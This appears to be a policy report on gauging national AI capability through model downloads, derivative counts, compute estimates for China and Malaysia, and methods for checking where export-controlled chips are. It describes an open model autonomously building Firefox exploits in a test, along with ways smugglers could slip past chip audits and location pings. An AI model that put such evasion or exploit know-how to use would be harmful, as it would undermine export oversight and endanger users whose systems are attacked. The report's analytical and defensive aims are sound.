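For some of their results, Longpre and colleagues trace each model back through its parents until they reach one with no known parent, and credit the downloads to that model's uploader. The method depends on what uploaders declare. If an uploader names no parent, the credit stays with that uploader, and if they name several, only the first counts.

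Most American open models with more than 100 billion weights build on Chinese ones, according to The AI Wire. These models can reasonably be credited either to the United States, where they were adapted and released, or to China, whose research they depend on.

### Where the downloaders are

All of these shares count downloads by the developer's country, so China's share would be the same if every download of a Chinese model came from Brazil. It is easy to mistake the developer's country for the downloader's. The Decoder wrote that over 44% of downloads of popular new models "now come from China", although the table beside that sentence shows where the models were developed.

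Hugging Face could supply the missing information. Its *Datasets Download Stats* explains that the company uses internet addresses to group one user's dataset downloads together, so its servers receive those addresses. Its *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid add-on that gives organisations a log of every request for their own models. Each entry includes the country, the region or city, and a scrambled user ID or internet address, and records whether the request was for the file itself or for details about it.

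Alibaba could use the logs for its Qwen models to find out how many requests came from Kenya or Germany, but outside researchers can't get those logs. No major host appears to publish downloads by the user's country for its whole site. Hugging Face could do so without identifying anyone, for example with a monthly table of downloads by country and model family that left out very small numbers. VPNs and rented servers would distort such a table, as they do the figures for chatbots and APIs.

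Hugging Face's spring report says that people typically use models most in the regions that develop them. If this is true of Chinese models, some of their growth reflects demand within China rather than spread to other countries. The report's text gives no national totals, so it isn't clear how much of the growth is domestic.

### Popular models and capable models

A few models account for nearly all downloads, and most of those are small. The AI Wire gives the main figures from Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026):

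- 1.5% of models have 99.2% of all downloads.
- Models with fewer than one billion weights have 83%.
- Models with more than 100 billion weights have 1%.

Hugging Face's spring report also says that the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads, but this seems to be a mistake. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for a different group, the 2,875 models that were in the weekly top 200 at any time in five years. That group is about 0.15% of the models on the Hub, so downloads are less concentrated than the spring report suggests.

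One of the most downloaded models is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into lists of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. It has only 22.7 million weights, according to Hugging Face, and had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. It is useful for search but can't write a program or answer a question.

凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a large model from Z.ai, solved 69% of the tasks in a software engineering test, against 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads soon after its release in September 2026, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small text-embedding model, averages that many every 80 minutes.

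The 83% and 1% shares exaggerate how much users prefer small models. They cover all downloads since the Hub began counting, and in its early years almost every model was small. There are also far more small models to choose from, and automated jobs mostly load small ones. Hugging Face's spring report cites a comparison of the ten most popular models in each size group. Among these, the typical model with one to nine billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as the typical model with more than 100 billion.

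Adjusting for size also changes which countries look successful. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of models of similar size and age. Two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had far fewer than expected. China's lead in total downloads therefore doesn't mean that its largest models are the most popular of their size.

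### One download can supply a state

Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has about 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to CloudRift's *The State of Open Coding AI Models in July 2026* (2026). It could be downloaded in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and it would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive.

If a defence ministry downloads Kimi K3 once and copies it to the army, a weapons laboratory and 50 universities, Hugging Face's download count rises by one. Each site needs a lot of expensive hardware to run the model, but none needs to contact Hugging Face again. If 10,000 of the country's citizens then download the same model at home, the count rises by 10,000 without giving the ministry anything new.

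Any state can get an open model from the day the developer publishes it, so the download count is irrelevant to a government that wants to know whether a rival can get the model. Counts are more useful for judging how widely companies and individuals have adopted a family of models, especially if they exclude repeat downloads.

### Derivative models

A derivative is a model made by altering another one. Training one takes some hardware and skill, so a trained derivative is better evidence of use than a download. Compressed copies also count as derivatives but take much less work to make, and about a fifth of Qwen's derivatives are GGUF conversions.

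The spring report counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 when it included every model that mentions Qwen in its tags. The narrower count rose to 151,448 in the summer report, with 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, as quoted by Constellation Research. It passed 170,000 by the fall report, according to 凤凰网. Comparing the broader spring count with the summer one would wrongly suggest that a quarter of the derivatives had disappeared.

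Lambert and Brand count new derivative models, excluding compressed copies and anything with five or fewer downloads. In February 2026, 70% of those they counted were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Qwen alone accounted for 69%. The filter misses some spam, which they say mostly explains an odd result for June 2024.

AI agents may make this measure less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub (the folders that hold models, datasets and apps). An agent could publish 50 slightly different versions of a model overnight, and each would count as a derivative even if nobody used it.

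Derivative counts also give little information about the country of the person who modified the model, and they miss models that are kept private. A bank or an army that adapts Qwen to its own documents has good reason not to upload the result.

### Traffic on inference marketplaces

OpenRouter sells access to many developers' models through one API and publishes how many tokens each model processes. Unlike download counts, these figures measure how much the models are used. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by open models on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

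The data cover only the ten most used open models each month. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, when no Meta model made the top ten, but people may still have been using Meta's models.

Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's figures because they found its customer base and choice of models too limited, and the data skewed towards models with no API elsewhere. Lambert and Brand are more confident, because downloads, derivatives and OpenRouter traffic all show Chinese models gaining quickly. However, the leading models differ by source. Qwen is far ahead in downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi had more than half of the OpenRouter tokens in January 2026.

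Marketplaces are an even worse guide to the balance between open and closed models. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reported in July 2026 that Chinese developers had made the six most popular models on OpenRouter, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked seventh. But many of Anthropic's customers buy directly from Anthropic, so OpenRouter's data leaves out their requests. On Vercel, a platform for building web applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June.

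Customers of these services don't receive the weights, so marketplace traffic is closer to a record of API use than of where weights go. OpenRouter also groups its published shares by the model developer's country, although it must have billing details for its paying customers.

### Identifying the model behind a product

Another approach is to start with a chatbot or other product and work out which model it uses. Some companies disclose this. For example, Hugging Face's spring report notes that the American startup Thinking Machines built all the model options in its Tinker service on open weights. Many other companies don't disclose which model they use, so testers have to rely on clues.

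Asking a chatbot which model it runs on is unreliable, because its operator can tell it what name to give, and a model trained on Claude's answers may call itself Claude.

Token counts are a better clue to which model a product uses. Each family of models has its own way of splitting text into tokens, and API customers can often see how many tokens a request used. If the counts for 1,000 unusual pieces of text exactly match Qwen's, the product probably splits text the way Qwen does. That doesn't prove it uses Qwen's weights, because the method is public and another developer could train a new model with it.

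A tester can also compare the product's answers with the original model's. An altered model usually keeps many of the original's output patterns, including the probabilities it assigns to different words. The comparison works best if the product reveals those probabilities, which most don't. It is less reliable because distillation can produce similar patterns in a model with entirely different weights, and because some products switch between several models depending on the question.

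The strongest test of whether one model was derived from another is to compare their weights. Further training usually changes most weights only slightly, so an altered copy of Qwen remains far closer to Qwen than an independently trained model would be. Researchers can make this comparison for any model on the Hub, even if its uploader didn't name a parent.

These tests could reveal which model a ministry's public chatbot uses, which download counts cannot show. But they are slow and work only on products that testers can access, which excludes most military and intelligence systems.

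### Stolen weights

If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, no public record changes. The theft creates no customs declaration or invoice and adds nothing to a download count. The developer still has its copy, so nothing is visibly missing.

A developer's network logs might show that its model weights were stolen. A model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 43 hours to copy at 10 megabytes a second, and a transfer that large should stand out. At 200 kilobytes a second, roughly what a video call uses, copying it would take three months and be much harder to notice. An employee with a portable drive could avoid the network. A developer that discovered a theft might also prefer not to announce it.

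Investigators who obtained a suspect copy could compare it with the original weights, and a close match would be very strong evidence. If they could only send requests to a product, they would have to rely on token counts and similar answers, which can't always distinguish theft from distillation. They would have nothing to test if a state ran the stolen model only on its own closed networks.

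## Converting hardware, access and downloads into what a state can do

Chips, cloud accounts, subscriptions and model files are inputs. What a state can do with them depends on how much compute it can use, how efficiently its developers train models, the best model it can get from someone else, and whether it has the people and institutions to use a model. Customs data and cluster inventories help measure compute, and download sites show which models are available. No record covers training efficiency or skill, so an analyst has to estimate both.

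### From inputs to results

Compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply:

Effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency here means how much capability a developer gets from each operation. If a laboratory's methods need a third as many operations as a rival's to reach a given level of capability, it can match the rival with a third of the chips. Effective compute limits the best model that a state's own developers can train.

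A state can use its own model or one that somebody else publishes or rents out, whichever is better. A country with 20,000 H100s and mediocre engineers may therefore have no better a model than a neighbour that runs a good downloaded model on two servers. Compute still limits how much work the model can do in a day, and someone has to find useful work for it and act on the results.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. A model that improves from 80% to 90% on a test may have gained more capability than one that improves from 50% to 60%, or it may have gained less. It therefore makes little sense to call one country's AI twice as capable as another's.

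Developers have the same trouble with their own models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, considers it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it misses whatever the model learns later, including much of its skill at science and coding.

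### Running a one-trillion-weight model

It is easier to work out how much hardware a particular task needs. Take an open model with a trillion weights. At 4 bits, or half a byte, for each weight, the file is:

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

A server with eight H200s has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of memory on its chips, so the model fits and leaves over 600 gigabytes for the text it is processing. The eight chips have a combined TPP of about 126,000, about 1% of the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule on remote access starts to apply. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140,000 a year.

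Four bits per weight is realistic. The published file of Moonshot's Kimi K3 averages about 4.5 bits per weight, so users get a compact version without compressing it themselves. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 4 bits per weight, it would need 1.5 terabytes, or two of these servers, which amount to 2% of the threshold.

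Sixteen chips are also few enough to go undetected in most of the records. A country that can't legally buy H200s could rent them, or smuggle in all sixteen in one shipment. If the 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities were all H200s, they would fill seven servers, each able to run a trillion-weight model.

### Serving a population and training a rival

One eight-chip server is enough for an office of 500 officials. Nick Corvino's estimate of Chinese demand, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, assumes that one H100e can process about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, eight chips could process 51 million tokens in an eight-hour day, enough for each official to use 100,000. A very large model would probably be slower, but a second or third server would make up for that.

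A national service with ten million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would keep about 5,200 H100e busy around the clock. People ask more questions in the afternoon than at night, so the provider needs spare capacity. If inference chips are busy 55% of the time, as Corvino assumes, the service would need about 9,500 H100e, or nearly 1,200 servers.

This estimate could easily be several times too high. Corvino allows only about 1,000 H100e for 300 million casual users who send 1,000 tokens a day, which implies about 15 times as many tokens per chip as the rate above, probably because small models can answer casual questions. A government that wanted everyone to have the best available model would need far more hardware than one that would accept a decent model.

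Training a rival model takes longer to produce benefits and requires all the chips at the same time. Developers measure the size of a training run by its total number of operations, often written as FLOP. An H100 can do about 985 trillion 16-bit operations a second and might average 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 8,000 H100s running for a year, or 32,000 running for three months.

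| Task | H100e needed | Compared with the 12 million TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Run a trillion-weight model for an office | 8 | 1% |
| Serve ten million regular users | About 9,500 | 12 times |
| Train with 10²⁵ operations in three months | About 3,200 | 4 times |
| Train with 10²⁶ operations in three months | About 32,000 | 42 times |

The training rows leave out failed runs, experiments and the cost of good data. Real projects also use more chips than the minimum. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic accelerators, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. That is over 6,000 times as many chips as in the server that could run such a model. Even DeepSeek's relatively cheap V3 run would have taken about 40 years on eight H100s.

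Adapting an existing model falls in between. A ministry that wants an open model to handle its own language or documents can often train a small set of additional weights on a few servers.

### How efficiency gains wear down a threshold

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves every four and a half months or so. A customer just under the new American threshold can rent about 760 H100s. If the trend continued and the customer had access to the new methods, far fewer chips would soon do the same job:

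| Years after November 2026 | H100s that could do the training work of 760 in 2026 | Threshold needed to cover them, in TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 760 | 12 million |
| 1 | 127 | 2 million |
| 2 | 21 | 330,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 56,000 |

After three years, the rule's threshold would have to fall to half a server to stop the same work. BIS can't realistically lower it that far, because hospitals and animation studios would then need licenses for their purchases. If the annual gain were threefold instead of sixfold, the last row would be 28 chips, still only four servers.

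Rules based on the number of training operations have the same weakness. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. When Anthropic supported California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, it called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for about 15 months of it.

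Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. backslashN worries that clusters too small for anyone to monitor may already be dangerous. But Vladimir Nesov replies that the figure is for "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more operations. Anthropic also thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, another developer would need more operations to get the same model.

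A small state may gain less from new methods than a large laboratory does. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many real techniques work like this, the table overstates how quickly a customer with a few hundred chips catches up. A small state may also gain less because laboratories keep their best methods secret.

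The leaders benefit from new methods too, so a fixed threshold can still keep a state behind them. It is much less effective at stopping that state from gaining a particular ability, such as finding flaws in a web browser, because the compute needed for that keeps falling whatever the leaders do.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A state that can't train efficiently can download a model from someone who can, though that model may be behind the best ones for sale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on a public index. Counting in days avoids some of the difficulty that Lewis describes, because nobody has to decide how much better one score is than another.

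On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Comparison | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General ability, Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Best at the time | 4 months |
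| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month average comes from Epoch AI's own index. Barry's estimate of a longer lag in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

Each of these numbers depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and it fell another day behind each day after that. A new release can cut the lag by months at once, so a single reading shows little about the trend. The comparison also leaves out models that laboratories haven't released. A government worried about what OpenAI or Anthropic can do internally should assume a longer lag.

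For most countries, though, the short lag between the best models on sale and the best downloadable ones matters more than any chip count. In December 2026, a government with two H200 servers could run a model that scored as well as the best one on sale at the start of September. This is equally true of Norway, Peru and Iran, so having a good model no longer distinguishes them. They differ in how many copies they can run and how they use them.

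This depends on a few companies continuing to publish models. If Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon stopped, the lag would grow by a day each day, but states would keep the models they had already downloaded.

### Local skill and AI agents

Economists use the term absorptive capacity for an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and apply useful outside knowledge. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that something similar decides which countries benefit most from a general-purpose technology such as electricity or computing. In his view, the country that spreads the technology through its whole economy gains most, even if another country invented it. Germany led in industrial chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead because it had a much wider pool of mechanical engineers, who brought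 new machine tools into one industry after another.

Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that new ways of fighting spread slowly if they are expensive or require a military to reorganise itself. Open weights remove much of the expense, but they don't change whether an army lets its junior officers act on new information.

On this view, two countries with the same servers and the same copy of Kimi could get very different results. A tax office with clean digital records could use the model to find fraud within weeks, while one with paper files in 40 regional offices would first have to spend years digitizing them. Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues found a weak link between AI readiness and better digital government, which is consistent with this view.

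The main counterargument is that AI agents now do much of the work that used to require local experts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but users hadn't yet received. Without human help, it worked out the flaw behind each fix and made webpages that could read files on a visitor's computer. Such attacks used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the best closed models.

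The experiment has limits. The researchers ran it offline, and the model didn't manage the same thing with Chrome. They also chose the target and built the test environment, which takes some skill. Breaking into a browser suits an agent particularly well because the attack either works or doesn't, and the agent can easily retry it thousands of times, whereas hardly any of a health ministry's work can be tested and repeated that way.

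Still, an intelligence service may need only a few successes, and a small team with two servers can attempt them. Ding's argument is about economy-wide growth over decades, which requires thousands of firms and offices to change how they work. Agents may eventually weaken that argument by doing some of the reorganising. They have already weakened it for espionage and cyberattacks, where a state with few engineers can now do things it couldn't have done in 2024.

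### A compute balance for China

For a country that wants to train leading models and serve a billion people, the amount of compute still matters a great deal. The most complete published balance for China is Aqib Zakaria's, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion to Corvino's article under the same title. Zakaria adds up the chips from each source:

| Source | Central estimate, H100e | 90% range |
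|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The bottom row's low and high ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends above them. The total would reach 4.8 million only if every estimate were far too low. If the errors are independent, a range of about 2.2 to 4 million is more reasonable.

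Replacing the smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median of 660,000 raises the total to about 3 million. With that figure, smuggled chips are a third of the chips inside China, which is why Epoch AI says they make up a third of China's compute. Their share falls to about a fifth if rented chips are included.

Rented compute is the largest and least certain item. Zakaria estimated it by starting from known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplying by a factor to account for undiscovered ones. The true figure could be much higher if Chinese companies also rent heavily from American providers. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud compute could be adding over 60% to China's total.

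Chinese developers seem able to use the rented chips for large-scale training, although Zakaria doubts it because of the delay in sending data over such distances. The heavy traffic in a training run is between servers in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing who starts the run from a laptop won't notice a delay of a tenth of a second. Alibaba and ByteDance also seem to have trained their best models this way. The new American rule is a more serious obstacle, and it could shrink this item considerably during 2027.

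Corvino also got a total of 2.8 million, but he started from the number of chips in use. He estimated that Chinese AI services keep 237,000 H100e busy at any moment. He raised this to 431,000 inference chips to allow for idle time, then added 128,000 for training. He divided the result, about 558,000, by 20%, his guess at the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are working at a given moment.

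This seems to count idle time twice, since the 558,000 already includes idle chips. The training work averages about 34,000 H100e over a year, so about 271,000 are in use at a given moment. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half of Corvino's answer. So the near-perfect match with Zakaria's total is weak support for it.

As another check, a reader's comment under Zakaria's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it counts 8-bit operations, it equals only 0.8 million.

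China's share of world compute depends on what an analyst counts:

- Chinese companies own just over 5%, without smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.
- About 10% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The United States received 72%.
- Chinese organisations can use about 14%, if Zakaria's total is right and the world has 20 million H100e.

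The last figure comes closest to measuring capability, but it combines chips that the Chinese government could requisition with chips that the owner of a rented data centre in, say, Johor, Malaysia, could switch off. It also treats all chips as equally useful, although Nvidia won't service a smuggled cluster and Huawei's chips may not reach their rated speed. If Chinese chips delivered half their rated performance, the total would fall by about 450,000 H100e.

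China's chips are also scattered. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Scattering hardly matters for inference, but the biggest training runs need a great many chips in one place.

The balance could change quickly. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Each counts as one H100e, so letting them in would increase the computing power inside China by a third. Trade statistics that combine China and Hong Kong would already include these chips, even though no Chinese laboratory can use them yet.

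### Malaysia as a host

Malaysia has the opposite problem because others use much of the compute on its territory. It imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, a third more than in all of 2024, according to Notebookcheck. At $20,000 to $40,000 per H100e, the range used earlier for customs data, that is between 160,000 and 320,000 H100e. Only a few countries could have received more in those months.

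Some of the hardware may not have stayed in Malaysia. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might legal shipments through a third place, which also distort the figures for Taiwan's trade with China. At the same prices, the missing $3.2 billion would be 80,000 to 160,000 H100e.

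Foreign customers use much of what remains. The biggest source of uncertainty in Zakaria's figure for rented compute is a single cluster in Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance, and Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres serve Alibaba. An analyst who counts these chips as China's has to subtract them from Malaysia's total, or the world total will count them twice.

Nobody publishes the share of Malaysia's AI chips that Malaysian organisations use, but it wouldn't have to be large. If the country had 200,000 H100e and local customers rented 5% of them, those 10,000 would be enough for the service for ten million people described above. A Malaysian ministry that wanted to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own would need 16 chips.

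Data centres give the host government some influence over foreign companies, through planning permission, electricity and tax. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activities that belong to a country's companies from those that take place on its soil. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain and Swiss territory to one. For Vietnam, they link companies to one position and territory to four. They add that neither kind of link is enough to show government control. Malaysia could close a data centre in Johor, but it couldn't easily take over the work done there, because the customers would keep their models and engineers and rent chips elsewhere.

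### The five-country company again

The invented company from the start of this report has its headquarters in A and its parent in B. It rents chips in C, adapts a model from D and serves users in E. In this example, it signs its own contracts, and its rented servers download the model's weights directly.

| Record | Country credited | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customs data | C | The servers entered C |
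| Cluster inventory | C | The chips are there |
| Chip ownership data | The landlord's home country | The company rents its chips |
| Services trade | C for the computing, A for the finished service | Each is the seller's country |
| Remote-access test in the November rule | A or B | It depends on the headquarters and the ultimate parent |
| Web traffic | E | The users are there |
| Public download shares | D | The developer is based there |
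| Hugging Face's private download log | C | The request came from a server in C |

A has a strong claim to the capability itself, since the company and probably its engineers are there. B's claim depends on how much control it has over the parent company. C could stop the work but could not easily continue it. The developer that made the original model is in D and could make the next one. People in E can use the service for as long as the company sells it to them.

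All five governments could also download the model's weights. If the model has a trillion weights, each government could run a copy on one server. The download count would probably rise by five, and the other records would probably stay the same.

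## Verifying where chips are and what they are used for

Most of the figures above depend on what companies choose to report. Verification replaces some of the trust in those reports with checks that are hard to fake. Chips are the easiest thing to check because each has a serial number and can be in only one place at a time. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is.

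Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe checks that BIS could have working in about a year. They keep a chip's location separate from who uses it and for what, since evidence of one is rarely evidence of the others. The main methods need different things from the companies and governments involved:

| Method | Manufacturer | Owner | Host state |
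|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number registry | Supplies serial numbers and first buyers | Reports every sale and move | Allows companies to share records of local resales |
| On-site audit | Provides a way to tell real chips from copies | Opens its racks and inventory | Lets inspectors in |
| Location signal | Puts a secret key in each chip and writes the software | Installs the software and keeps the chip online | Allows the signals and, ideally, servers nearby |
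| Attested workload record | Makes chips that can sign a record of what they ran | Keeps the records and shows them to a checker | Permits disclosure of the data |

### A list to check against

An inspector who finds 9,000 chips in a building needs to know whether there should be 10,000, and BIS usually can't tell them. Its licence applications and export filings show how many chips were shipped over the years, not how many are in a building today. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the general record-keeping rules don't cover inventory logs either. Only "Data Center Validated End Users", which BIS has approved in advance, must keep such logs and report twice a year.

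A registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and address. CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice for every export, re-export and change of ownership. Resale makes tracking difficult because chips can pass through many small resellers in several countries. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. That could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

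With a registry, the serial number in the Shanghai bank's filings would have led investigators to the last company that reported owning the GB300 rack. They would still have had to find out what that company did with the rack.

### How many chips an inspector has to count

Checking every chip takes a long time, but a random sample can work well. If 5% of the chips on the list are missing, each chip the inspector picks has a 95% chance of being there. The chance that all 60 chips in a sample are there is:

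0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

The inspector therefore finds at least one gap about 95% of the time. This is true of a site with 10,000 chips or 100,000. Smaller gaps are much harder to find. For a site with 10,000 chips:

| Chips missing | Chance that a sample of 60 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 95% | About 60 |
| 100 (1%) | 45% | About 300 |
| 16 (0.16%) | 9% | About 1,700 |

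Audits are much better at catching large-scale diversion than at stopping a state from running one good model, because sixteen H200s are enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro. If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were unaccounted for, as reported at Megaspeed, a random check of seven chips would find at least one missing about 96% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the inspector picks each chip separately. Smugglers tend to move whole servers or racks, so checking 60 chips in one rack is closer to making one pick. The inspector also has to recognise a fake. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants set up dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. If half the dummies fooled the inspector, the 95% would fall to 78%. Avellar and Grunewald suggest switching on some of the chips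 and having them prove their identity cryptographically, which a dummy server can't do.

Because travel is expensive, auditors could instead inspect sites by live video, telling staff where to point the camera and asking them to hold up a code. Staff could not then pass off recorded footage as live, but a live deepfake might still fool the auditor.

Another option is to ask the owner to send particular chips to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald consider the burden small because data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45% a year in one study of A100s and H100s. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips replaces 45 a year, so a request for 60 would more than double the work. The burden would be small only if BIS spread its requests over many owners. Newer racks may also be harder to take apart, since a GB300 rack holds its GPUs in trays of four.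 The check could also miss smuggled chips, because 48 hours may be long enough to fly one back from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur.

### Timing a reply from the chip

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a data centre's walls block GPS signals, which are also easy to fake. The main alternative is to time a reply, or "ping", from the chip. A landmark server, whose location the checker knows, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. No other chip has that key, so a different computer near the server couldn't answer in its place.

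Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back:

Greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the chip's reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign the reply.

Suppose an owner says a chip is in Johor, just across the water from Singapore. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fibre, so a reply in five milliseconds rules Hong Kong out. Ruling out China is harder for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds, which leaves very little time for signing the reply.

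A cheat can delay a chip's reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark server, while a slow one could mean a distant chip or a bad connection. Avellar and Grunewald warn that private cables could make a distant chip seem closer. This could work if the checker based the cut-off on ordinary internet routes, which are slow and indirect. Signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious checker would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean only that the chip is within about 1,500 km. An attacker could also take over a landmark server or try to extract a chip's key.

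A smuggler can also avoid a location check by leaving the chip disconnected from the landmark servers. The checker then knows that the chip has stopped responding, but not where it is. Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't respond either. CSET therefore values location checks mainly for the leads they generate and the costs they impose on smugglers.

In another approach, neighbouring machines confirm that they are still together. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes this as less intrusive because it does not reveal the machines' exact location. The check would catch someone who removed one server, but a smuggler who moved the whole group could still pass it.

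Researchers disagree about how well these methods work. Avellar and Grunewald rate both pings and return requests as highly effective, though they base their ratings on judgement rather than tests. CSET ranks pings above return requests and video, and recommends combining them with physical inspections. It also thinks the shortcomings of location checks have had too little attention, which seems right because an owner can easily switch a chip off.

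### Prototypes and working systems

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposed the timing method for export controls and judged a software-only version feasible and fairly cheap. According to later accounts, IAPS estimated that the software would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

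Developers have demonstrated a basic version of location verification on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as reference points. In 2025, Reuters reported, citing two sources, that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips for security. This is evidence that tracking works when the owner wants it to, but not that it works when the owner has a reason to deceive the tracker.

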